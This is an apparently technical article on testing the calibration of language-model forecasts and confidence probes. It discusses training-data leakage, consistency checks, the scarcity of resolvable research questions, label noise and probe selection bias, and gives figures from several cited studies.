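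Questions that researchers write from old news reports have a related problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on one such dataset, without giving it any articles. It answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The model could not have known about the events, so it must have learned from the wording which questions tend to resolve as yes.

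Stated training cutoffs are also not fully reliable. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gives October 2023 as its cutoff, in line with OpenAI's documentation, and normally responds that it has no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues stated in the prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November, which officials had announced only on 8 November. They caution that this may not be leakage, because the press had discussed a possible visit in October and the model could have guessed the date. They suggest leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff.

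A common check for leakage compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check does not work. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer, and split the questions by date. Four of the five did significantly better on the older half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score, probably because a model legitimately knows more about the situation shortly after its cutoff than about the situation a year later. Zhang and Stadie prove that one cannot separate this effect from memory using scores alone, however many questions there are.

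Their solution is to look for a sudden jump at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. They tested it by training two copies of an open model on the same news-style documents, with the outcomes removed for one copy. A single document that stated the outcome improved the Brier score on its question by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. Even a vague memory can greatly reduce the error. If a model would give 0.60 to an event that happened without remembering the outcome, and a vague memory raises that to 0.80, its squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.04.

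The method found one clear jump when applied to real models. GPT-5.5's score relative to real-time forecasts by two related models was 0.078 better just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after it, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. This probably overstates the effect on each question, because the jump in the experiment with planted leakage was about twice the average inflation. A separate comparison with models from other companies found no significant jump for GPT-5.5 or three other leading models. But that comparison could reliably detect only jumps of at least 0.05 to 0.11, so it does not rule out leakage in their backtests.

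Tests for leakage, like calibration tests, need large samples. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured how much memory of later events improves forecasts of US economic growth by models that read central bank statements. The estimated improvement was a few percent of the forecast error, but 50 quarters of data could reliably detect only improvements of 8.8% or more. Asking the models directly was more informative. Given only the date of a quarter, six of seven modern models were significantly better than a series of models trained only on earlier text at telling whether growth had exceeded 2%. The comparison models are essential because some models that could not have known most of the outcomes still had an AUROC of up to 0.64. A tester who used 0.5 as the baseline would have mistaken these models' general expectations about different periods for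 memory.

With these precautions, a backtest is still useful, particularly for detecting overconfidence. Leaked answers usually make a model right more often, so a readout that is overconfident in a backtest is probably at least as overconfident about the future. Passing a backtest is weaker evidence of good calibration. The precautions also leave few questions for a new model. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026, less than five months after its cutoff. With a three-month margin, only three to eight weeks of usable events were available on the day of release, all of them close to the cutoff. Good calibration over those few weeks may not carry over to questions about the following years.

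### Models replaced while questions are pending

A forward test avoids leakage, but the model may be out of date by the time the answers arrive. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, changed hands 17 times from February 2024 onwards. The median stay was about seven weeks, and the release dates in Epoch AI's own table also give 48 days. GPT-4 had led for about a year before that, and the longest lead since, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports. The pace may vary, since Claude Fable 5, which took the lead on 9 June 2026, still held it in the table twelve weeks later, at the beginning of September.

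With a mean delay of 12 months, about 12% of questions resolve within seven weeks. A tester who posts 20 questions a month from the day a model is released will have posted about 32 and received two answers when another model takes the lead seven weeks later. Posting 240 questions on the first day would produce about 30 answers in the same period, but all the forecasts would share one date and depend on the same events.

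Many users keep a model long after it loses the top position, but those who switch cannot assume that the old results apply to the new model. The tester can at least put every pending question to the new model on its release day. This saves the work of writing new questions and part of the waiting time, but the answers that have already arrived count only for the old model.

### Consistency checks as an immediate substitute

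Some faults are visible without any answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ask a model several logically related questions and test whether its probabilities fit together. They use ten such checks. The simplest requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. Another requires that

P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B).

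Inconsistency is measured here by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model's probabilities. A model fails a check if its probabilities are at least as inconsistent as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the checks that compared an event with its opposite, using questions from forecasting sites.

To find out whether consistency predicts accuracy, the study compared the violations of a range of forecasters with their Brier scores on resolved questions. Violations of the conditional rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles, so the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The event-and-opposite check was much less dependable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the same two sets. The study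 covers only a few models, and part of the correlation arises because stronger models do better at both tasks. General ability does not seem to explain all of it, since error rates on a standard knowledge test had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores.

These correlations help to rank forecasters, but they do not measure calibration. The Brier score also depends on discrimination, and a model can be more consistent than its rivals and still be badly overconfident. Always answering 50% passes seven of the ten checks, including the one for opposites. A forecaster that believes a fair coin lands heads two times in three can pass all ten. It gives 2/3 to heads, 1/3 to tails and 4/9 to two heads in a row. These probabilities are consistent with each other, and only tossing the coin can show that they are wrong.

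Failing a consistency check is stronger evidence than passing one. If a model's probabilities for events and their opposites add up to 1.1 on average, they are five points too high on average, because exactly one statement in each pair comes true. A calibration test on a few dozen resolved questions could not establish a five-point bias as firmly. But the check detects only this overall bias, so an overconfident model that gives 0.95 and 0.05 when the true probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20 still passes.

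Making a model consistent does not make it accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to reduce violations of particular consistency checks. The adjusted forecasts did better on those checks, but neither their results on other checks nor their Brier scores reliably improved. Training a model to pass consistency checks could therefore remove the correlation between consistency and accuracy that made the checks informative. The study's long-range benchmark has 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, and until then nobody can tell whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

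## The supply of research questions with checkable answers

Consistency checks do not replace resolved questions, and for a readout on research claims these have to come from research. Call a research question resolvable if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone states the question before anyone knows the result.
2. A criterion that other people can apply settles it.
3. The answer is absent from the model's training data.

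Without the first condition, question writers can select and word questions when they already know the answers. Without the second, the score depends on who does the scoring. The third excludes answers that the model could remember.

### From specified experiments to alignment methods

An experiment with a written protocol can meet all three conditions. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a benchmark called EDB-Bio from hypotheses such as "drug D lowers the activity of gene G in cell line C". Such a hypothesis counts as supported if the activity shows a statistically significant change in the stated direction by a factor of more than about 1.4. Anyone with the data can apply this rule. However, the hypotheses come from existing public data, so they fail the first condition and may fail the third.

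*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) took more care to avoid overlap with training data. Its 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology come from papers published after March 2025. Experts still wrote the questions knowing the results.

A replication repeats a published study with new data, so the question is known before the result. The largest recent set comes from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports SCORE's replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. If success means a statistically significant result in the original pattern, 49.3% of the papers replicated. Thirteen criteria gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A readout that averaged 50% on these papers could look almost calibrated, 21 points too high or 25 points too low, depending on the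 criterion. Some criteria are more sensible than others (the highest rate comes from pooling the new data with the original study, which had already found the effect), but the question has to specify one in advance.

SCORE researchers also extracted every claim from a subsample of 200 papers, and 89.6% of the 3,066 claims were statistically significant. On questions drawn from such papers, a model that always predicts a significant result would be right about 90% of the time, even with no information about the experiments.

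Mathematical conjectures have the clearest criterion. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, all from a catalogue of problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The check covers only the formal statement, which may not capture the intended problem. On another Erdős problem, an earlier AI system disproved the conjecture under one reading of "density", proved it under a second, and left it open under a third. Some conjectures may also never resolve, because neither they nor their negations follow from the axioms.

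The question "Does this alignment method work?" fails the second condition because it doesn't specify the model, the measure or the comparison. An alignment method is a technique for making an AI model behave as its developers intend. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) makes questions about AI methods answerable by narrowing them. One of its examples compares two jailbreaking methods, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, on three benchmarks. The method with the higher success rate on more of the benchmarks wins.

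The narrow question resolves, but the original one remains open because a method can win on today's benchmarks and fail on a more capable model. Competent people may also read the same evidence differently. In another part of SCORE, at least five analysts reanalysed the data of each of 100 papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. A tester could let a panel decide the answers, but the test would then measure how well the readout predicts the panel's verdicts. Dropping the questions that never resolve would probably bias the sample toward clearer cases.

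### How many answers exist

Two more papers supply questions with checkable answers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) pairs AI methods from 724 public leaderboards, and each question is which of the two scored higher. Its main test set has 869 pairs, and a second has 705 pairs from papers published in 2024 or later. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pools forecasts for 103 findings from four replication projects.

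The table divides answers at December 2025, the training cutoff of GPT-5.5. "None guaranteed" means the selection rules do not require any answer to be newer than that.

| Dataset | Answered questions | Sources behind them | Answers after December 2025 | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, test set | 1,585 pairs | Number of papers not stated | None | Wins on most of at least three benchmarks |
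| Mule and colleagues, test sets | 869 and 705 pairs | At most 693 ideas; 46 leaderboards | None guaranteed | Higher benchmark score |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 405 | At most 405 papers | None guaranteed | Published result, with an answer key, numerical range or expert rubric |
| Igoe and colleagues, test set | 6,000 | Three databases | None guaranteed | Fixed statistical thresholds |
| Gordon and colleagues | 103 | About 100 papers | None | Significant effect in the original direction |
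| SCORE replications | 274 | 164 papers | All, by publication date | Significant effect in the original pattern |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | 5 of 68 | 5 problems | All | Proof or disproof checked in Lean |

Only the last two rows clearly pass the newness test, with 279 answers between them. A forecasting competition described in the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* adds 41 replications of claims about health behaviour. None of these 320 answers concerns AI research. The publication date also overstates how new the SCORE answers are, because the first two rounds of the same competition used SCORE outcomes and later entrants received them.

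Answers lose their value for testing a model once they could be in its training data. Every pair in Wen and colleagues' test set contained at least one idea from after June 2024, the cutoff of the model they trained, but all the pairs predate GPT-5.5's cutoff. The SCORE outcomes will also lose their value for testing models trained on text from after April 2026.

The number of questions also overstates the independent evidence, since questions from one paper share its data and methods and so have correlated errors. Pairing methods makes this worse, because ten methods on a leaderboard form 45 pairs from only ten results. Mule and colleagues' 705 newer pairs average about 15 per leaderboard, a number that six methods are enough to produce.

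The five Erdős answers are a selected sample because they come only from conjectures that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, resolved. A tester can get an answer for all 68 conjectures by asking whether the model will resolve each one within the benchmark's limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two under those limits. A readout that gave 3% every time would match this result almost exactly, and with only two successes the test would have little power to detect a worse readout. Other sets of open problems are similar in size or larger, including HorizonMath with 101 and OEIS Open with 492, but Adamczewski and Bloom consider the mathematical significance of the OEIS conjectures uncertain.

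Forecasts are much easier to collect than outcomes. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* covers forecasts for 3,000 papers, while SCORE's teams replicated 164. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, forecasters made forecasts for 41 claims, 26 of which have replication outcomes.

Writing SciPredict's questions from finished papers cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert time, or about $830 and 18 hours per question. Running new experiments takes far longer. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which researchers had implemented for another study, spending an average of 103 hours on each idea. At that rate, the 137 answers needed to detect a ten-point gap at a stated confidence of 0.80 would take about 14,000 hours, or seven years of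 full-time work for one person.

### What wrong answers do to the test

The calculations so far assume that the recorded answers are correct. Suppose instead that each one is wrong with probability e, whatever the readout stated. If the model's answers are truly right with frequency p, a scorer will mark them right in two cases: they are right and the record is correct, or they are wrong and the record is wrong too. The recorded frequency is therefore

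p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e.

With p = 0.95 and e = 0.05, this gives 0.905, so a perfectly calibrated readout looks 4.5 points overconfident. The columns below use error rates similar to those in real datasets. When annotators for Wen and colleagues cross-checked random samples of 400 pairs, they found 11% mislabelled in the first round and 2.5% in the fourth.

| True frequency | Recorded if e = 2.5% | Recorded if e = 5% | Recorded if e = 11% |
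|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.734 |
| 0.95 | 0.928 | 0.905 | 0.851 |
| 0.99 | 0.966 | 0.941 | 0.882 |

Wrong recorded answers pull every observed frequency towards one half, which makes a calibrated readout look too extreme. Adding questions does not remove this bias and makes the test more likely to reject a calibrated readout. If the error rate e is 5% and every stated confidence is 0.95, a one-sided test for overconfidence rejects a calibrated readout about half the time with 100 questions, about 90% of the time with 300, and practically always with 1,000.

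Wrong labels do the most damage for answers given with near certainty. Even if the model is always right, its recorded error rate will equal the share of wrong labels. So no readout, however good, can show an error rate below 1% on a dataset with 2.5% wrong labels.

A tester who knows the mislabelling rate e can compare the results with p(1 − 2e) + e instead of the stated probability p. But e is usually an estimate. If reviewers find that 2.5% of a sample of 400 answers are mislabelled, that is compatible with a true rate between about 1.4% and 4.5%, so answers stated at 0.95 could be expected to be recorded as correct anywhere from 91% to 94% of the time. Reviewers also miss some errors, so the rate they find is likely to be too low.

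Replications err mostly in one direction, because a small sample can miss a real effect. Gordon and colleagues note that two of their four projects had about 90% power to detect an effect of the published size. Published effects tend to be inflated, and if the real effect is half the published size, that power falls to about 37%. If 80% of a set of claims are true and every real effect is half its published size, only about 30% of the replications will succeed. A readout that correctly gave each claim an 80% chance of being true would then look 50 percentage points overconfident. A third project reduced this problem by collecting more data after a first failure, until it had 90% power to detect half the original effect.

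A forecaster can avoid the mismatch by predicting whether this replication, with its planned sample size, will give a significant result. The forecasters in these projects did so and knew the planned power, but their average market price was 0.63, while 49% of the findings replicated. However, a readout scored on replication results gives probabilities about a study's outcome, and someone relying on a research claim wants to know whether the claim is true.

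### Manufactured questions

Researchers need not wait for answers they can produce themselves. A small machine-learning experiment may finish in hours, and the Lean checker can establish whether a proof is valid without the risk of an annotator's mistake. Existing databases also yield questions in bulk. EDB-Bio, for example, has 96,000 training questions in addition to its test set. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating questions about world events in bulk from prediction markets, public statistics and text collected from the web. With 1,000 independent answers at one confidence level, a tester can detect overconfidence of less than four percentage points, which is far smaller than any set of research questions that are expensive to answer could reveal.

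Producing questions in bulk creates other problems. In a dataset generated from news reports, Paleka and colleagues found a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. They judged, admittedly subjectively, that more than 90% of the dataset's questions were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. Better question writing can fix this. A harder problem is that bulk production makes up for scarcity only if calibration on easily resolved questions carries over to questions that are hard to resolve or contested.

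Igoe and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the premise. They trained a classifier on two of their three biological domains (drug effects on genes, genes that cancer cells depend on, and genetic associations with human traits) and tested it on the third. Calibration carried over to the new domain, but discrimination did not. The classifier retained from 70% (for drug effects) to 26% (for genetic associations) of the fully trained classifier's Brier performance.

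This result is encouraging but covers an easy case, because the researchers balanced every domain so that exactly half of the hypotheses were true. A readout that has learned this base rate in one domain can use it unchanged in another. In real research, the share of true hypotheses varies and nobody knows it in advance. Suppose a readout is calibrated where half the hypotheses are true, and is then applied in a field where 30% are true but the evidence is equally informative. Only 63% of the hypotheses it gives a probability of 0.80 will be true.

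Something like this may have happened in the replication competition. In the second round, which used SCORE claims, the teams' forecasts were fairly well calibrated, and the best entry from each of the 15 teams beat the Brier score of 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. In the third round, on health behaviour claims, only 8 of 15 did, and the claims with the highest confidence replicated much less often than forecast. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had grown used to the earlier replication rate of 55%, and the new rate was 46%. It also warns against drawing strong conclusions about calibration from 41 claims. That caution is justified, because a nine-point difference between samples of 130 and 41 is only about one standard error.

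SciPredict gives stronger evidence against the premise. Models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were right about 20% of the time however confident they were, so any calibration they had on other subjects did not carry over. Human experts could tell which questions were predictable, since they were right about 5% of the time on those they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable.

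People may also have trouble transferring their forecasting skill from replications to new experiments. Prediction markets correctly classified 73% of the replications in the pooled data, but *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* found little evidence that researchers could predict the results of 22 new hypothesis tests. Forecasters of a replication can look up the original p-value, which predicts success fairly well, but a new experiment has no earlier p-value to look up. With only 22 hypotheses, the failure could also be due to chance.

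Studies of AI research ideas have so far measured whether accuracy transfers, which does not establish whether calibration does. The system that Wen and colleagues trained chose the better idea in 77% of published pairs and in 21 of 33 unpublished pairs (63.6%). The 95% interval for the unpublished pairs runs from about 45% to 80%, so the result is compatible with both full transfer (77%) and guessing (50%).

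Checking the premise for a new field requires answers to hard-to-check questions from that field. Even if a tester knows the readout's calibration on easy-to-check questions exactly, finding out whether it is ten points worse on hard-to-check ones still takes the full 137 answers to hard-to-check questions. Easy-to-check questions can reduce that number only indirectly, by showing how much calibration varies between fields. If the gap at 0.80 varied between fields with a standard deviation of five points, a prior based on that variation would add as much information to the Bayesian analysis as about 64 resolved questions in the new field. But estimating the variation takes many fields. With only three, as in EDB-Bio, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. The new field also has to resemble the others, which is doubtful for contested questions such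 as whether an alignment method works.

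## Validating an internal probe on a small question set

A model's stated confidence can be tested as soon as the model writes it, but a probe must first be trained on questions with known answers. Such questions are scarce in research, and each one used for training leaves one fewer for the test.

### Training a correctness probe

To train a correctness probe, researchers let the model answer questions whose answers they know, and mark each answer as right or wrong. They also record the model's activations at a chosen point, such as the last token before the answer. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a typical small model). If h is this list, the simplest probe gives the probability

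p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))),

where w holds one weight for each number in h. The researchers choose w and b to get the best total logarithmic score on the marked answers.

Because the logarithmic score is proper, this procedure moves p towards the true frequency of right answers, provided that the questions far outnumber the weights. With fewer questions than weights, some choice of w will almost always reproduce every label, even if the labels are random. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, fitted a probe to a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to about 200 trivia questions. On the questions used for the fit, the probe had an ECE of at most 0.002 and a perfect AUROC of 1, but these figures contain no information about calibration. When Tran scored each question with a probe fitted without it, the ECE was 0.118 and the AUROC was 0.848. Part of the 0.118 is noise, since the noise floor for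 195 questions in ten bins is about 0.07.

A probe needs separate questions for fitting its weights, for choosing its layer and design, and for the final test. It may need more for recalibration, which stretches or shifts its probabilities to match observed frequencies. A model's stated confidence needs no fitting or choice of layer, so nearly all the questions can be used to test it.

A few labels can be enough to rank answers. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified answers by whether their activations lay closer to the average for right answers or for wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this rule reached an AUROC of 0.69 with 25 labelled examples from the old model GPT-2, 90% of the AUROC it reached with the full data.

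Getting the probabilities right is harder. Suppose a calibrated probe gives 0.8 to half of the answers and 0.2 to the rest, and someone recalibrates it using a slope estimated from 30 questions. The slope estimate has a standard error of about 0.33, and an estimate one standard error too low would change a correct 0.80 to 0.72.

### A probe for news forecasts

Sarfati and colleagues did not face this shortage. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained further on forecasting. It answered questions from OpenForesight, a dataset built from news reports. One question was which court would hold the first hearing of a rapper charged with a terror offence. The model reasoned, wrote a short answer and gave a probability that the answer was correct. Another language model then judged whether the answer matched the true one.

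The probes came in three types, each combining one layer's activations over the text up to a chosen point. Mean pooling averages them over all tokens. Attention pooling learns to give some tokens more weight than others. A covariance probe also uses how pairs of activation patterns vary together across the text. Sarfati and colleagues trained each type at every one of the model's 36 layers and at seven points in the reasoning, for a total of 756 probes. The training set had about 52,000 questions with one answer each, and they held out a tenth of these to decide when to stop training. The forecasting model had been trained on the same questions, so its activations on them may differ from those on new questions, which should make the probe's task on the test set harder.

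Layers 19 to 24 gave the best discrimination. Attention probes ranked answers well but were persistently overconfident, and Sarfati and colleagues chose a covariance probe at layer 21 that uses activations from late in the reasoning. They also trained probes for GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, two models that had not been trained to forecast.

| Model and questions | ECE of the probe | ECE of stated confidence |
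|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, OpenForesight | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, OpenForesight | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, OpenForesight | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probe had the lower ECE in every row. On the main test set, however, both readouts had an AUROC of about 0.76, so the probe separated right from wrong answers no better than the stated confidence did. Its advantage was the scale of its probabilities, which it had learned from tens of thousands of outcomes, while nobody had adjusted the stated confidence. Using the same outcomes to fit a curve from stated confidence to observed frequency might have removed much of the difference in ECE.

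The results on the other two news sources are less reassuring about the probe. With 1,788 Sky Sports questions, the noise floor is only 0.023 even if repeated answers to a question add no information, so the probe's ECE of 0.064 must include real miscalibration. On Al Jazeera questions, the probe had a higher ECE than the stated confidence did on the original test set. Someone who had validated the probe on OpenForesight and then used it on Al Jazeera questions would have trusted it too much.

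### How low is an ECE of 0.044?

The main test set contains 3,020 samples, ten answers to each of 302 questions. With ten bins, the noise floor would be about 0.018 if all 3,020 samples were independent and 0.057 if the ten answers to each question were redundant. The probe's calibration error of 0.044 lies between the two.

The truth probably lies between those extremes. Probes that used only the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76, which suggests that the probe's probability depends mainly on the question and is similar for all ten answers. But the answers do vary. In a related experiment on almost the same questions, the share of answers that agreed with a question's most common answer fell from 66% to 30% as the researchers made the sampling more random. If the errors on two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,020 samples count as about 550 independent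 ones and the noise floor is 0.042.

An ECE of 0.044 is therefore compatible with a perfectly calibrated probe and with one that is off by about four points on average. The evidence of miscalibration is clearer for the stated confidence, whose ECE of 0.093 is above both noise floors. Its worst error is on answers stated at 0.93, which are right 70% of the time, and that gap is also too large to be luck. In the related experiment, about 22% of the answers had confidences above 0.9. A similar share here would come from roughly 66 questions, and even if these count as only 66 answers, the gap is about seven standard errors.

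The evidence that the probe is better calibrated than the stated confidence is stronger than the evidence that the probe is calibrated. Both ECEs come from the same outcomes, but some noise remains in their difference because the two readouts put the same answer into different bins. If the ten answers to a question are redundant, the overall share of right answers has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. The 4.9-point difference between the two ECEs is small enough to need an interval.

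A cluster bootstrap over the 302 questions would give a confidence interval for the difference between 0.044 and 0.093. Sarfati and colleagues report such intervals for other results, but not for this difference. Anyone with the original outcomes could compute the missing interval without resolving more questions.

### Choosing the best of many probes

According to the appendix, Sarfati and colleagues scored all 756 probes on the 302 test questions and chose layer 21 at the end of the reasoning because the best covariance probe was there. They used the held-out training questions only to decide when to stop training each probe. The 0.044 figure therefore comes from the same questions that helped select the probe.

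Testing several probes and picking the best can make an overconfident probe look well calibrated. Suppose each probe assigns a probability of 0.80 to 40 answers, but only 70% of such answers are right in the long run. A single probe has a 17% chance of getting 31 to 33 answers right, which would make it look calibrated to within 2.5 points. If a tester tries ten such probes and their results are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one will look this good. The tester may then report that probe as well calibrated, but on new questions it will be overconfident by ten points on average, like the others.

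Real probes share the same test questions, so their chance errors are correlated and selecting the best one distorts its score less than it would if the probes were independent. In the forecasting study, a calibrated readout's ECE varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.014 on 302 independent answers and 0.0045 on 3,020. The lowest of ten independent values lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations below their mean. If the grid amounts to ten independent choices, selecting the lowest ECE would therefore make the winner's ECE look better by roughly 0.007 to 0.02.

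Selecting from even 756 fully independent options would lower the ECE by only about 0.045. The real effect must be much smaller, because probes at neighbouring layers give similar probabilities and because Sarfati and colleagues chose the layer mainly for its discrimination. Selection can explain part of the 0.049 difference from the stated confidence, but hardly all of it. It matters more for the claim that the probe is well calibrated, since a correction of one or two points is large compared with 4.4 points.

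For the GLM models, they avoided the problem by fitting the probes to 11,835 answers from 3,945 questions, choosing the layer and type on 1,930 other answers, and testing on another 2,960. The differences in ECE, 0.233 and 0.153, are also much larger than on the forecasting model. These two results are therefore stronger evidence that a probe can be better calibrated than a model's unadjusted stated confidence. They do not show that every such probe is calibrated, because the probe's ECE of 0.102 on GLM-4.5-Air is well above even the higher noise floor.

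The probe's gain in discrimination over stated confidence is less certain for GLM-4.7-Flash than for GLM-4.5-Air. GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer during its reasoning, where the probe could use the draft. On the 423 answers that had no such draft and had a usable stated confidence, the probe's AUROC was 0.055 higher (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111). The corresponding gain for GLM-4.5-Air was 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149).

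Selecting a probe on the data used to evaluate it does not always bias the result much. Cho and colleagues checked their results with nested cross-validation. They divided the questions into five parts, chose the layer and design using four, evaluated the choice on the fifth, and rotated the parts. They estimated the selection bias in the AUROC at +0.005 for one model and −0.026 for another, which they call negligible. However, they had 817 questions and measured discrimination rather than calibration. With only a hundred questions, chance could affect the selection much more.

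### Mathematics, with intervals

Sarfati and colleagues reported intervals for a test on mathematics. They trained probes on 3,999 problems from one dataset and tested them on 145 harder competition problems, with four answers per problem. They used two models, the ordinary Qwen3-8B and a version they had trained with a method that rewards accurate stated confidence. The table compares each probe with the best alternative readout.

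| Model | Measure | Probe | Best alternative | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AUROC | 0.894 | 0.752 | +0.143 (0.090 to 0.197) |
| Qwen3-8B | ECE | 0.083 | 0.270 | −0.187 (−0.227 to −0.117) |
| Calibration-trained | AUROC | 0.929 | 0.865 | +0.064 (0.023 to 0.109) |
| Calibration-trained | ECE | 0.143 | 0.125 | +0.040 (0.009 to 0.074) |

On the ordinary model the probe was better at both discrimination and calibration. Here the alternative with the best ECE was a recalibrated token probability, so recalibration on easier problems did not carry over to the harder ones. On the other model, recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. (The listed difference of 0.040 does not match the two ECEs, which differ by 0.018, but both values lie inside the interval.)

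The choice between a probe and a stated confidence therefore depends on the purpose and on how much work has gone into the stated confidence. The probe was better on both models for deciding which answers to check first, because this requires only discrimination.

### Where probes win, tie and fail to transfer

The largest gains in calibration come from factual questions. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, fitted a probe to 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and used separate TriviaQA questions to choose its layer. They tested it on four datasets, with 1,000 questions from each and ten answers per question. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

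| Dataset | Share of answers right | ECE of the probe | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.015 | 0.178 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.014 | 0.529 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.078 | 0.436 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.075 | 0.661 |

The result on EntityQuestions is impressive because the model is right far less often there than on TriviaQA, where the probe was trained. A probe that had learned only the model's accuracy on TriviaQA would have been badly overconfident. On NQ-open and SimpleQA, the probe's calibration was clearly worse, though still far better than that of the model's stated confidence. On mathematics problems, the probe could still rank answers, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

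Xi and colleagues also found that the probe mainly separates questions the model can answer from those it can't. Its AUROC was only 0.65 among different answers to the same question.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared probes with stated confidence on 1,800 samples from each of three domains, using 60% for training and 40% for testing. The best probes trained on activations recorded after the model answered lowered the ECE by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on mathematics. The reduction on mathematics was only 0.01 with activations recorded before the answer. Kale selected the samples so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any dataset, and kept the same mix in training and testing. The comparison therefore does not show how the probes would perform in a domain where the model is right much less often.

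Ghosh and colleagues predicted in advance that agreement among sampled answers would be best calibrated, followed by the probe and then stated confidence. The observed order was the reverse, with ECEs of 0.043 for agreement, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for stated confidence. The difference between the worst and the best was 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.016 to 0.027. The study is weaker evidence against probes because the probe was trained to predict disagreement among answers instead of correctness, and the stated confidence had been recalibrated. But anyone who can set aside some resolved questions can recalibrate stated confidence, so a probe has to be better calibrated than that to be worth using.

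In the same study, changing the number of bins changed the probe's ECE by more than the difference being tested. On the 842 questions with all three readouts, the ECE was 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on only the words of the question. In 12 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, the probe did not outperform this classifier at the first layer where the probe became informative. A probe for research claims could similarly learn that some topics have a high success rate, and it would then be useful only while the topics stayed the same.

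Probes do not always discriminate better than token probabilities. Cho and colleagues found a large advantage for probes on TruthfulQA, where models confidently repeat common misconceptions. On three standard datasets, however, a token probability reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as the 0.91 to 0.97 for the rule based on activations. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than chance on the other datasets, with average AUROCs from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. Training on several datasets raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five larger models. All these figures come from answers that the researchers supplied, so results might differ for answers the models generate themselves.

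A probe with excellent results on a related task may be useless for the task that matters. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted errors into the intermediate steps of arithmetic problems. Their probes detected these errors with an AUROC above 0.98 but were little better than chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. This does not show that a probe trained on final answers would fail.

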